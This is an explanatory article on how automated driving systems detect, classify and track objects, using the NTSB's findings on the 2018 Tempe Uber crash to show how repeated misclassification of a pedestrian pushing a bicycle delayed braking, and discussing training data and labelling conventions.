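# Late classification of pedestrians walking bicycles by automated driving systems, and its effect on emergency braking

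## From sensor return to braking command

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task on the routes and in the conditions its developers designed it for. To drive among other road users, an ADS must detect objects, which means registering that something is at a particular place in the scene, and classify them as vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles or other types. It can detect an object seconds before it classifies it correctly. The vehicle keeps moving in the meantime, and whether it brakes depends on how its developers programmed it to treat an object it has located but not identified.

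The best-documented case is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, in which an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the vehicle's sensors and software in enough detail for the crash to serve as a worked example here.

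An ADS steers, accelerates and brakes along the whole route, so most of its braking can be early and gentle. The automatic emergency braking (AEB) in ordinary cars instead assists a human driver, and brakes by itself only when a collision is imminent. The Uber vehicle, a Volvo XC90, had both. Its factory AEB warned the driver of an impending collision and braked if the driver did nothing. It could act for pedestrians and cyclists at speeds of up to 43 mph, and could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist. Engaging Uber's ADS switched the AEB off. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and would probably misread signals, and that the brake module had no way to prioritize competing commands from the two systems.

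### Lidar, radar and cameras

Lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times how long each takes to come back from whatever it strikes. The time gives the distance, and many thousands of these returns form a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does the same with radio waves, and it can also use the shift in frequency of the returning wave to measure how fast an object is moving towards or away from the vehicle. Cameras record the light that reaches them without sending out any signal.

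Cameras supply colour and texture, lidar supplies depth and accurate shape, and radar supplies range and velocity even in bad weather, according to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026), a single-author preprint. Developers combine the sensors so that one compensates for the weakness of another.

Uber's vehicle carried eight radars, eleven cameras and a single roof-mounted lidar with a range of over 100 metres in every direction. The radars alternated between a narrow scan that reached up to 180 metres and a wide one that reached up to 65 metres. A camera's range depended on the object's size and visibility. Because these ranges differed, the system may first detect a distant object by radar, which gives a decent estimate of its speed but very little information about its shape.

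### The steps in between

Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the classical ADS as a pipeline of separate modules, each working on the output of the one before. The following chain splits their perception module into its parts.

| Step | Takes in | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Reflected laser light and radio waves, ambient light | Point clouds, radar returns, images |
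| Detection | Sensor data from one moment | A position, orientation and shape for each object |
| Classification | The sensor data that belong to one object | A class, with a score |
| Tracking | Detections from successive moments | An identity, speed and direction for each object |
| Path prediction | Class, earlier positions, map | One or more likely future paths |
| Planning | Predicted paths, map, route | A path and speed for the vehicle itself |
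| Control | The planned path and speed | Commands to brakes, steering and throttle |

The boundaries between processing stages vary slightly in real software. In TIER IV's *Perception*, an archived design document for the open-source driving software Autoware, the detection component outputs an object's class and a confidence figure along with its position and shape.

A detection covers only one moment, so the software also has to track objects over time. For example, if one lidar sweep shows an object 40 metres ahead and the next, a tenth of a second later, shows one 38 metres ahead, the software has to establish that they are the same object. *Building Towards End-to-End Machine Learning Autonomy* (Sun, 2025), from the driverless car company Motional, divides tracking into fusing the information from the detectors, linking detections over time and estimating motion. A common tool is the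 Kalman filter, which uses a model of motion to predict where the object should be next, compares the prediction with the noisy measurement, and corrects its estimate. After a few rounds the object has a tracking history, which is a record of earlier positions from which the software can estimate speed and direction. An object that lidar has just detected has a position but no tracking history yet.

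The planner then compares the predicted paths of other road users with the vehicle's own. If a predicted path crossed the vehicle's, Uber's ADS either adjusted its plan, for instance by slowing down, or started its hazard avoidance procedure.

Kapse points out that object detection typically passes on a bounding box and a class label but leaves out the rest of the scene, and that a small error early in the chain can grow into a serious one later. The planner cannot recheck the lidar points, so if the label is wrong, it plans with the wrong label.

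### How a classifier scores an object

The classifier in such a chain is usually a neural network, a large set of adjustable weights arranged in layers. Its input is the points and pixels that belong to an object. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer into features, which are numbers that are high when a particular pattern is present, such as an upright outline or a thin ring about the size of a wheel. Developers train the network on many labelled examples, adjusting the weights until it classifies most of them correctly.

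The last layer turns the features into one raw score for each class on a fixed list. A standard function called softmax then converts the raw scores into shares that add up to one. If the raw scores are s₁ to sₙ, the share of class i is

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ)).

A classifier that can choose only pedestrian, bicycle or vehicle might, at one moment, give a person pushing a bicycle raw scores of 1.6 for pedestrian, 2.0 for bicycle and 0.5 for vehicle (all scores here are invented). The exponentials are 4.95, 7.39 and 1.65, which sum to 13.99, so the shares are 0.35, 0.53 and 0.12. The classifier passes the label "bicycle" to the next stage, although its lead over "pedestrian" is fairly small.

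Because the shares must add up to one, any evidence for a wheel lowers the share for "pedestrian", even though a wheel next to a walking person is no evidence that the person is absent. The labels also come from a fixed list. The Robot Operating System (ROS), a common software framework for robots, has a message format called *ObjectClassification* with twelve labels, including car, bicycle, pedestrian, animal and unknown. Each label has a probability between 0 and 1, and none stands for a person with a bicycle. Uber's shorter list consisted of vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, and "other" for objects that the system detected but could not identify.

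A share of 0.53 for "bicycle" also does not measure how likely it is that an object is there at all, which is a separate estimate based on different evidence. If laser pulses return from the same patch of road on every sweep, something solid is there, and the returns would be just as persistent from a person, a bicycle or a piece of furniture. The object's existence can therefore be nearly certain while its class scores remain close together. The Autoware Foundation's published interface for Autoware stores each object's existence probability in one field and its possible classes, with confidence levels, in another. Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* also has separate switches for whether to trust a given sensor input on an object's existence and on its class.

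A high softmax score means that one class is far ahead of the others on the list, but that class can still be wrong, particularly when the object looks unlike anything in the network's training data.

### Classification delay

Classification delay is the time from when the system first detects an object to when it assigns the correct class and keeps it. The example below shows the same person with the bicycle over two and a half seconds, again with invented figures. The correct class is pedestrian, since the person is on foot.

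| Time since first detection | Existence | Pedestrian | Bicycle | Vehicle | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | Vehicle |
| 0.5 s | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | Bicycle |
| 1.0 s | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 | Pedestrian |
| 1.5 s | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.07 | Bicycle |
| 2.0 s | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.05 | Pedestrian |
| 2.5 s | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.03 | Pedestrian |

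The delay is 2.0 seconds. The correct label first appears after one second but disappears half a second later, so it does not count. At 45 mph, the highest speed Uber allowed its test vehicles in the Tempe area, a vehicle travels about 40 metres in two seconds.

Only someone reading the record afterwards can measure the delay, because at the one-second mark nothing in the data shows whether the "pedestrian" label will last. The later steps use whatever label is current. Developers can make the label change less often by requiring a new class to score highest several times in a row before the system adopts it, but this also adds delay. If the system never assigns the correct class, the delay never ends. This happened in Tempe, where the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

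### Why the class matters to the predicted path

Recognising an object narrows down what it is likely to do next, which lets the vehicle make progress without ignoring people. TIER IV gives this usual reason for classifying objects, even though it would be simpler to avoid them all. A vehicle that allows for every movement an unidentified object could make may be unable to move, while one that treats every object as stationary can keep moving but risks hitting a pedestrian at an intersection.

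Cars mostly follow lanes and cannot move sideways, while a person on foot can turn on the spot and set off across the road. Prediction software accounts for these differences. *map_based_prediction*, the documentation of an Autoware module, lists the object's label among the module's required inputs. The module predicts that cars, buses and trucks will follow the shape of the road and that people will move in a straight line in their current direction. Around a crosswalk, it adds a path to the far side for a pedestrian or cyclist who is moving towards the crosswalk or has stopped near it.

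Uber's system similarly gave each classified object a typical goal and combined it with the object's tracking history to predict its path. For a vehicle in a travel lane, the goal would generally be to continue along that lane in the direction of traffic. If the system misclassified a person halfway across the road as a vehicle, it would predict that she would continue along the next lane, away from the car, when she was about to step in front of it.

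A wrong class does not always produce a wrong path. The Autoware module also predicts a straight-line path for a car that is in a lane but moving at an angle to it, so a pedestrian misclassified as a car could still get roughly the right path if the tracker has her direction of movement. The effect of a misclassification therefore depends on the rules used to predict paths.

An object's class also affects tracking. Autoware's tracker uses different motion models for pedestrians, bicycles, cars and unknown objects, and the class affects how far apart two detections can be and still count as the same object. Autoware runs the pedestrian and bicycle models side by side so that an object can switch between those classes without disrupting the track. By default, the tracker estimates the velocity of unknown objects but does not pass it on.

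### Systems that learn several steps together

Developers of some newer systems no longer train each step separately. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this change to the risk that developers tune a perception module for detection measures that have little to do with good planning. In an end-to-end system, developers train the steps jointly, so an error in the final driving behaviour also adjusts the weights that process the raw sensor data. The term "end-to-end" now covers a wide range of designs. Sun, at Motional, describes a single model that covers only the parts of tracking. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which a human driver must supervise, as one network that runs from camera input to the vehicle's controls.

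Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, describes its own system in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). By the company's account, it trains the driving model end to end, but the model still produces explicit objects with attributes, and a separate onboard layer checks the paths it generates before the vehicle follows them. One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said this component is needed when, for example, an object appears from behind a parked car and milliseconds matter.

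The choice between these designs affects whether an investigator can measure classification delay. If a system outputs objects and classes, the investigator can read from the log when each label appeared. A single network that turns camera images into braking commands may produce no labels to time, although it must still respond to the same ambiguous shape.

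## What the Tempe crash recordings show

Uber's test vehicle logged the labels it assigned, so investigators could trace how the system classified the pedestrian from first detection to impact. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was walking east across the northbound lanes of Mill Avenue in Tempe, pushing a bicycle at her left side. The Volvo was heading north in the right-hand through lane, on its second loop of an 11.2-mile test route. The automated driving system had been driving for about 19 minutes. One Uber employee, the vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

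Uber gave the NTSB the ADS data for the whole trip and a playback of what the sensors had registered, and investigators used them to build a timeline. They compared the speed and motion data with data from the Volvo's factory-fitted recorders and found the two consistent. Those recorders held no data on how the ADS classified objects, so the timeline relies on Uber's data for the classes and predicted paths. The ADS reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

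### The second-by-second record

The times in the table count back from the actual impact. "Static" means that the system expected the object to stay where it was.

| Time to impact | Speed | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the Volvo's path |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | "Other" (lidar) | Static; not in the Volvo's path |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle (lidar) | Static; not in the Volvo's path |
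| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left through lane, next to the Volvo |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Alternates between vehicle and "other" (lidar) | Alternates between static and along the left through lane |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle (lidar) | Static; not in the Volvo's path |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left through lane, next to the Volvo |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | "Other" (lidar) | Static; partly in the Volvo's path |
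| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle (lidar) | In the Volvo's lane; fully in its path |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle (lidar) | Unchanged; an alert sounds |
| Impact | 39 mph | Bicycle | |

The ADS detected Herzberg early. The radar first registered her about 107 metres ahead of the Volvo and 3 metres out from the median. The lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, at a distance of about 99 metres, calculated from the recorded speed. That was near the limit of the lidar's stated range, so it probably could not have detected her much sooner. The ADS tracked her from then until the crash.

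For the first 4.1 seconds after detecting the pedestrian, the system did not predict that she would enter the Volvo's path. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the left through lane. The system had labelled her a vehicle and predicted that she would continue along that lane with the traffic, although she was walking across it. Each time the label changed, the system discarded her tracking history and usually went back to predicting that she would not move.

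At 1.5 seconds before impact, the pedestrian was partly in the Volvo's lane. The ADS still treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her on the right. She was walking from the Volvo's left to its right, so this plan would have taken the car into her path. The plan remained valid for two more data points. At 1.2 seconds, with about 22 metres left, the ADS could no longer steer around her and detected an emergency. It then withheld braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do, before sounding an alert and planning a gradual slowdown instead of emergency braking.

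The speed column shows the Volvo slowing for a right turn at Curry Road, about 120 metres beyond the crash site, not braking for the pedestrian. The ADS had generated the plan for that turn 3.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB could not establish whether the slowdown planned 0.2 seconds before impact began before the operator took the steering wheel at 0.02 seconds. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the collision.

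Some of these figures differ from those in the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published in May 2018. That report stated that the system first detected the pedestrian about 6 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 43 mph, and recognized an emergency at 1.3 seconds. It also stated that the system was not designed to alert the operator, whereas the final report records an auditory alert at 0.2 seconds. The NTSB had marked the preliminary report as subject to correction, so the final figures take precedence.

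### The class that never came

The system never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, so "late classification" understates what happened. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said the system "waffled" between vehicle, bicycle and "other", according to Transport Topics (2019).

The label that lasted longest was "bicycle", which the system gave Herzberg for 1.1 seconds and then again for the final 1.2 seconds. It was partly right, since there was a bicycle in the road. But the system expected a bicycle in a travel lane to move along it in the direction of traffic, and Herzberg was crossing on foot. When the system last labelled her a bicycle, it still correctly recognised the emergency, because by then it had detected her directly in the Volvo's path.

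In both its final report and its *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, the NTSB says the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and the system's design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. This explains the wrong predicted path better than it explains the wrong class. The final report also states that the system could identify pedestrians away from a crosswalk but did not assign them the goal of crossing the road. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured velocity, as long as it continued to classify the person as a pedestrian.

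The NTSB also attributes the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to her location rather than her appearance. Her outline with the bicycle may have contributed, but that is an inference. The published timeline lists labels without scores, so readers cannot tell from it how close the classifier came to choosing "pedestrian" at any moment, or which features counted against that label.

### What the sensors had to work with

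The road was dry and there was no rain. Mill Avenue had six street lights within about 180 metres of the crash site, and the police found five of them working. The Volvo was coming from the south, and the two nearest lights stood 14 and 17 metres south of the point of impact, one on each side of the road. The light that was out was 48 metres further north.

Herzberg wore a dark coat, blue jeans and white shoes. Her red bicycle had reflectors on the stem and pedals but none on the wheel spokes, and the ones it had faced along the bicycle, not towards the Volvo. US rules require side reflectors on new bicycles sold for road use, but hers was not new and investigators could not determine when she got it. A small headlight appears to have been on, but it pointed across the road and is barely visible on the video.

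The pedestrian was walking east and the Volvo was approaching from the south, so her body was between the car and the bicycle. The sensors therefore had a side view of a walking person with a bicycle behind her. At impact, both bicycle tyres left marks on the front bumper, which confirms that the bicycle was still side-on to the car.

The pedestrian first becomes visible about 2 seconds before impact in the video from Uber's forward-facing dash camera. Her shoes appear first, then the rims of the bicycle's wheels. About a second later, she looks over her right shoulder towards the car. She also appears about 2 seconds before impact in the recording from the automated driving system's own forward camera.

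By that point the lidar had been detecting her for more than 3 seconds and had already produced the first "bicycle" label. Darkness affects lidar and radar much less than cameras, and every label is listed in the timeline as coming from lidar or radar. The cameras probably contributed little until the last 2 seconds, which would have left the classifier to rely mostly on shape and motion.

The NTSB warned that the dash-camera video was unlikely to match the operator's view because of the night-time conditions and the camera's resolution and lens quality. Its investigators visited the site at the same time of night in the days after the crash and found the visibility "considerably greater than depicted on the video recording". They concluded that the street lights would have lit the pedestrian's path well enough for the operator to detect her movements.

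The final report's account of the lighting differs from that of the preliminary report, which stated that the pedestrian crossed in a section "not directly illuminated by the roadway lighting". That statement described the videos. The final report could also draw on the site visits, so its account deserves more weight.

Four nights after the crash, the Tempe police tested how far away a pedestrian could be seen. An officer of about Herzberg's height, in similar dark clothing, stood along Herzberg's likely route with a bicycle at her left side. Another officer drove the same Volvo towards the site at 5 mph and reported seeing her from 194 metres away. This distance is best treated as an upper limit, because it is much easier to spot a pedestrian when driving slowly and looking for one than when meeting one unexpectedly at 44 mph. The NTSB separately checked for obstructions and found that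 the operator had a clear line of sight from first detection until impact.

### The operator's part

Uber's inward-facing camera recorded the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, throughout the drive. While the Volvo was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in roughly the last 3 minutes. The final glance began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds. It started just before the radar first detected Herzberg and ended after the ADS recognised an emergency.

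Video-streaming records showed that Vasquez's account was playing a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed information from the ADS, but the tablet recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her attorneys later said that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat.

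The NTSB also considered what an attentive driver could have done. At first detection the Volvo was still in a curve, where drivers do not usually scan beyond their own lanes, so even an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg. The car came onto the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from the crash site, and she would then have been within an attentive driver's normal field of view. Full braking begun within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and begin to respond.

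In July 2023 Vasquez, whom prosecutors had charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the driving environment and the operation of the ADS, because her personal cell phone visually distracted her throughout the trip. It named three contributing factors at Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, and attributed all three to the unit's inadequate safety culture:

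- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- ineffective oversight of vehicle operators
- a lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency

It then added two further factors:

- the impaired pedestrian's crossing of Mill Avenue outside a crosswalk
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

Automation complacency is the tendency of people to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car, and supervisors rarely reviewed the videos from the inward-facing cameras. Herzberg had methamphetamine in her blood at a level that the NTSB considered a strong indication of impairment, but the NTSB found only that her decision to cross was "possibly"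 due to diminished perception and judgment.

The NTSB mentioned classification in a separate finding, but not in the probable cause or the list of contributing factors. It found that Uber did not adequately manage the anticipated risk of its system's limitations, including the system's inability in this crash to classify the pedestrian and predict her path correctly. The NTSB regarded such errors as normal in a system under development, and thought Uber should have expected them and provided other safeguards. Uber had instead switched off one safeguard, the Volvo's own AEB.

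Uber could have foreseen that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported meeting such pedestrians and were trained to expect them. The brick paving on the median next to the crash site looked like a footpath, although signs there directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 116 metres to the north.

The ADS's misclassification of Herzberg can therefore help explain why it planned no response to her until 1.5 seconds before impact, but the NTSB's account does not support treating the misclassification as the cause of her death. Sumwalt described the actions of both the ADS and the operator as "symptoms of a deeper problem", Uber's ineffective safety culture, according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019). The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote in a concurring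 statement that automation had "played a significant part" in the crash, but that humans could have prevented it.

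## The view that the classifier had not learned the shape

Early explanations attributed the Tempe crash to the software that recognises objects. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, said in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Video Shows Moments Before Uber Robot Car Rammed Into Pedestrian* that the crash appeared to be "a serious failure of the Uber perception system". He had only the police video as evidence, and "perception" includes detection and tracking as well as classification.

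A narrower version of this view is that Uber's developers had trained the classifier on too few people pushing bicycles, so it could not match the pedestrian's outline to the "pedestrian" class and kept changing its label as the car approached. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), a study of responsibility for safety-critical AI, summarises the accident report in similar terms: the classifier failed to consistently categorise the object as a pedestrian with a bicycle. But Uber's list of object classes did not include that category, so the fault may have been in the list as well as in the training.

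The NTSB attributed the missing "pedestrian" label to where Herzberg was crossing, so the argument that her outline was the cause is based mostly on how classifiers behave in general.

### One outline with features of two classes

People are hard to recognise even without a bicycle. The survey *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) attributes this to their varied clothing and postures, and notes that their appearance can change further when something hides part of them.

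A bicycle adds features that the network has learned to associate with another class. From the side, a standing adult is about half a metre wide and a bicycle is about 1.7 metres long, so more than a metre of the bicycle extends past the person. A box around both is about the same size as a box around a cyclist and contains much the same parts: two wheels, a frame, a torso and a head. The main difference is that the person's feet are on the ground beside the bicycle instead of on the pedals.

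The detector also has to separate the points into objects. A simple method groups points that lie close together, so it may group a person with the bicycle they are pushing, which is only a few centimetres away. The classifier must then assign a single class to the combined outline. If the detector separates the two, the classifier receives a person and a bicycle, one partly hidden by the other, and later steps have to determine that they are moving together.

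Some detectors look for parts instead of whole outlines. *Objective Bicycle Occlusion Level Classification using a Deformable Parts-Based Model* (2025) describes an earlier camera method that finds a bicycle by the ellipses of its wheels. This method should work equally well on pushed and ridden bicycles, but it does not indicate whether the person is walking. The paper also describes a night-time camera method that lit the scene with near-infrared light, which parts of bicycles and motorcycles sometimes absorbed. Many automotive lidars also use near-infrared light and could miss parts of a bicycle for the same reason.

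### Few laser points at long range

A lidar sends out its pulses at fixed angles, so the gaps between them widen with distance. For a person of height h and width w at distance R, the number of points is roughly

N ≈ (h × w) / (R² × a × b),

where a and b are the vertical and horizontal angles between neighbouring pulses, in radians. Because the distance is squared, a person at 100 metres receives about one eleventh as many points as the same person at 30 metres.

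The table assumes 0.4 degrees between rows of pulses and 0.2 degrees between pulses in a row. It also assumes a person 1.7 metres tall and 0.5 metres wide who reflects every pulse. These are round figures for illustration, not the specification of Uber's lidar.

| Distance | Gap between rows | Gap within a row | Points on the person | Rows crossing a 0.7 m wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.70 m | 0.35 m | 3 or 4 | 1 |
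| 50 m | 0.35 m | 0.17 m | 14 | 2 |
| 30 m | 0.21 m | 0.10 m | 39 | 3 |

A lidar with 64 such rows, sweeping ten times a second, would send out about 1.15 million pulses a second. That rate is realistic, since Scale AI, a data-labelling company, lists up to 1.39 million points a second for the lidar used in nuScenes, a public dataset of driving scenes. Scale AI lists that lidar's range as 80 to 100 metres, but with usable returns only up to 70 metres. Halving both gaps would quadruple the number of points, to 14 at 100 metres and about 155 at 30 metres.

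Three or four lidar points can show that something is there and roughly how tall it is, but they can't show a wheel, because only one row of pulses crosses it and most of those pulses miss the thin tyre. Combining ten successive sweeps would give about 35 points at 100 metres, but the sweeps take a second, and a person walks about 1.4 metres in that time. The software has to estimate that movement before it can line the points up, so the classifier would then depend on the tracker.

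Cameras also capture less detail at a distance. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Omran and colleagues (2016) reduced the resolution of the correct pixel labels for their street images and compared the result with the original labels. They scored the match by intersection over union, the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. After a 32-fold reduction, cars still scored 88.0 percent, but persons scored 69.4, bicycles 65.6 and riders 62.3. No classifier was involved, so the loss came entirely from the lower resolution.

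Based on the recorded speeds, the Volvo in Tempe was about 50 metres from the pedestrian when the system first labelled her a bicycle. Before that, the label switched between "vehicle" and "other" while she was further away, where the lidar probably returned few points. Sparse data explain those earlier labels better than a mixed outline does, because a system confused by an outline that is part person and part bicycle should switch between those two classes, and this one never labelled her a pedestrian. But distance alone does not explain why the label was still "bicycle" 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was only 22 metres away and the lidar assumed above would have returned about 70 points from her body.

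### Few examples to learn from

A classifier can also fail at close range if its training data contain too few examples of a shape. During training, the error on each example is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class, and training reduces the sum of these errors. Suppose, using invented figures, that one pedestrian in 500 is pushing a bicycle, and that the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.35 for this person and 0.95 for each of the other 499. The rare example has an error of 1.05, while the errors on the others add up to 25.6.

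Classifying the rare example perfectly would reduce the total loss by 1.05, while raising the probability assigned to the correct class for the ordinary examples from 0.95 to 0.96 would reduce it by 5.2. Ordinary pedestrians therefore have more influence on the weights, even though the network already classifies them well.

Real datasets can be about this unbalanced. The *data card nuScenes* lists these numbers of labelled boxes for people:

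| Category | Boxes |
|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 |
| Child | 2,066 |
| Stroller | 1,072 |
| Wheelchair | 503 |
| Personal mobility device | 395 |

There are about 400 adult boxes for every wheelchair box. Each person gets a new box in every labelled frame, so the 503 wheelchair boxes represent far fewer than 503 wheelchair users. People pushing bicycles have no category of their own, so these figures do not measure how rare such people are in the dataset.

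Combinations of rare conditions are even rarer. If one pedestrian in 500 is pushing a bicycle and one image in 20 shows a street at night, only about one pedestrian in 10,000 will be pushing a bicycle at night. Some datasets have no such examples because they contain only daytime images. Cityscapes is one of these, according to its *Dataset Overview*.

*Pedestrians With Objects* (Bagwell, Das and O'Neal, 2021), a patent application by the robotaxi company Zoox, states that existing methods may misclassify rare objects, such as a pedestrian with an object, or may not be trained to classify them. Patent applicants have a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of existing methods, and the application gives no error rates for this claim.

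### Scores that swing until the object is close

When two classes have similar scores, the higher-scoring one can change from one frame to the next. The lidar rows strike slightly different parts of the body in each sweep, and the legs open and close as the person walks. At 100 metres, a single lost point can be a quarter or more of the lidar data on the person.

Suppose the raw score for the correct class is on average 0.4 higher than the score for its closest rival. If this lead is normally distributed across frames with a standard deviation of 0.8, the wrong class will be ahead in about 31 percent of frames, or about three times a second at ten frames a second. If the average lead grows to 2.0 as the object comes closer, that falls to about 0.6 percent of frames.

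In this example, the label settles as the car approaches because the correct class was already slightly ahead. If the network has learned to associate the shape with the wrong class, more sensor data will make the wrong label more stable. The repeated label changes in Tempe between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact could have resulted from near-equal scores. The steady "bicycle" label over the last 1.2 seconds looks more like a consistent error, although the class list may have contributed.

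### How datasets label a person pushing a bicycle

A network learns from the labels annotators assign, so inconsistent labels can also produce near-equal scores. If annotators label 60 percent of nearly identical examples "pedestrian" and the rest "cyclist", the total error is lowest when the network gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.6. Adding more examples with the same split will not raise that score.

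Cordts and colleagues define a "person" as someone who would mainly use their legs to move. The class explicitly includes people pushing a bicycle and people standing next to one with both legs on the same side. Someone standing astride a bicycle would therefore be a "rider". The boundary between the classes depends on the position of one leg, which 14 lidar points are unlikely to show.

For the other datasets in the table, the label for the person follows from the published class lists and definitions.

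| Dataset | Person pushing a bicycle | The bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Person (explicit rule) | Labelled separately |
| EuroCity Persons | Pedestrian (implied) | Ridden bicycles get their own box; several riderless ones close together share a box |
| nuScenes | Adult or child (implied) | Has its own class |
| KITTI | Pedestrian (implied) | No class of its own; possibly "misc" |
| Waymo Open Dataset, boxes | Pedestrian (implied) | No class of its own |
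| Waymo Open Dataset, image pixels | Pedestrian (implied) | Labelled separately |

Geiger, Lenz and colleagues introduced KITTI, traffic recordings from a station wagon with cameras and a lidar, in *Vision meets Robotics*. Its object labels include pedestrian, cyclist, person sitting and "misc", according to the dataset catalogue Dataset Ninja. Waymo's Open Dataset has four classes for boxes (vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs) but 28 for the pixels of its camera images. The 28 classes separate bicycles from cyclists and include a "Pedestrian Object" class. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) has separate boxes for a rider and what the person is riding. The camera dataset nuImages records whether each bicycle has a rider, according to Dataset Ninja, so a person pushing a bicycle could appear there as an adult next to a bicycle without a rider.

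None of these datasets seems to label a person pushing a bicycle as a cyclist, but only some label the bicycle as a separate object. A network trained only on KITTI's or Waymo's boxes has no "bicycle" class to assign to a pushed bicycle, which makes it more likely to treat bicycle shapes as evidence of a cyclist.

The datasets' labels differ more for wheelchair users and baby buggies. EuroCity Persons classes both wheelchairs and buggies as vehicles that a person rides. Cityscapes counts wheelchair users as riders but puts buggies in a leftover class with luggage and movable bins. nuScenes has a wheelchair category under pedestrians. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) reports that CityPersons divides people into pedestrians, riders, sitting persons and people in unusual postures, while LLVIP labels everyone, including riders, "person". A developer who combines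 such datasets without reconciling the labels will train the network on contradictory examples.

Benchmarks simplify the labels further. *nuScenes* (Caesar et al., 2020) reduces the dataset's 23 classes to 10 for the detection task. It merges children into "pedestrian" and leaves out strollers, wheelchairs and personal mobility devices, so a detector could miss every wheelchair user in the dataset without lowering its score.

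Labelling conventions affect the outline too. Cityscapes does not allow holes in objects, so anything visible through a bicycle frame counts as part of the bicycle. If the bicycle is between the camera and the person pushing it, pixels that show the person's legs through the frame are labelled "bicycle". In Tempe the pedestrian's body was on the side nearer the car, so a convention like this would have mattered less.

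ASAM, an industry standards body, has proposed a common label format, OpenLABEL, in which label files can point to shared definitions of the classes. This would make contradictions between datasets easier to find, but someone would still have to decide how to classify a pushed bicycle.

### Errors that are worse in one direction

Mori, Brown and Peters (2023), in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, argue that nobody has clearly defined what an automated vehicle needs to classify. In practice, they say, the requirements come from datasets whose categories have no clear connection to safety or the law.

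As an alternative, they use the German road traffic regulations to list how a car must behave towards each kind of object, such as letting pedestrians cross at a crossing, and they merge objects that require identical behaviour. They arrange the resulting categories in a tree that runs from few requirements to many, then split some categories further by how severe a collision would be and how unpredictably the object may move. The method produces 49 legal and safety categories, compared with 23 classes in nuScenes, the most in any object-detection driving dataset they considered.

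The paper also criticises how researchers score classifiers. The usual training error treats all wrong classes alike, although confusing a person with a pole can be much more dangerous than confusing a tree with a pole. Some researchers have proposed measuring severity by the distance between two classes in a hierarchy, which is the same in both directions. Mori and colleagues point out, however, that mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than mistaking a dog for a child.

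If Uber's system labelled a pedestrian as a bicycle, it could fail to predict that the person would cross the road, because it assumed that a bicycle in a travel lane would continue along that lane. Labelling a cyclist as a pedestrian would probably do less harm, since the system would still predict the cyclist's path from the measured velocity.

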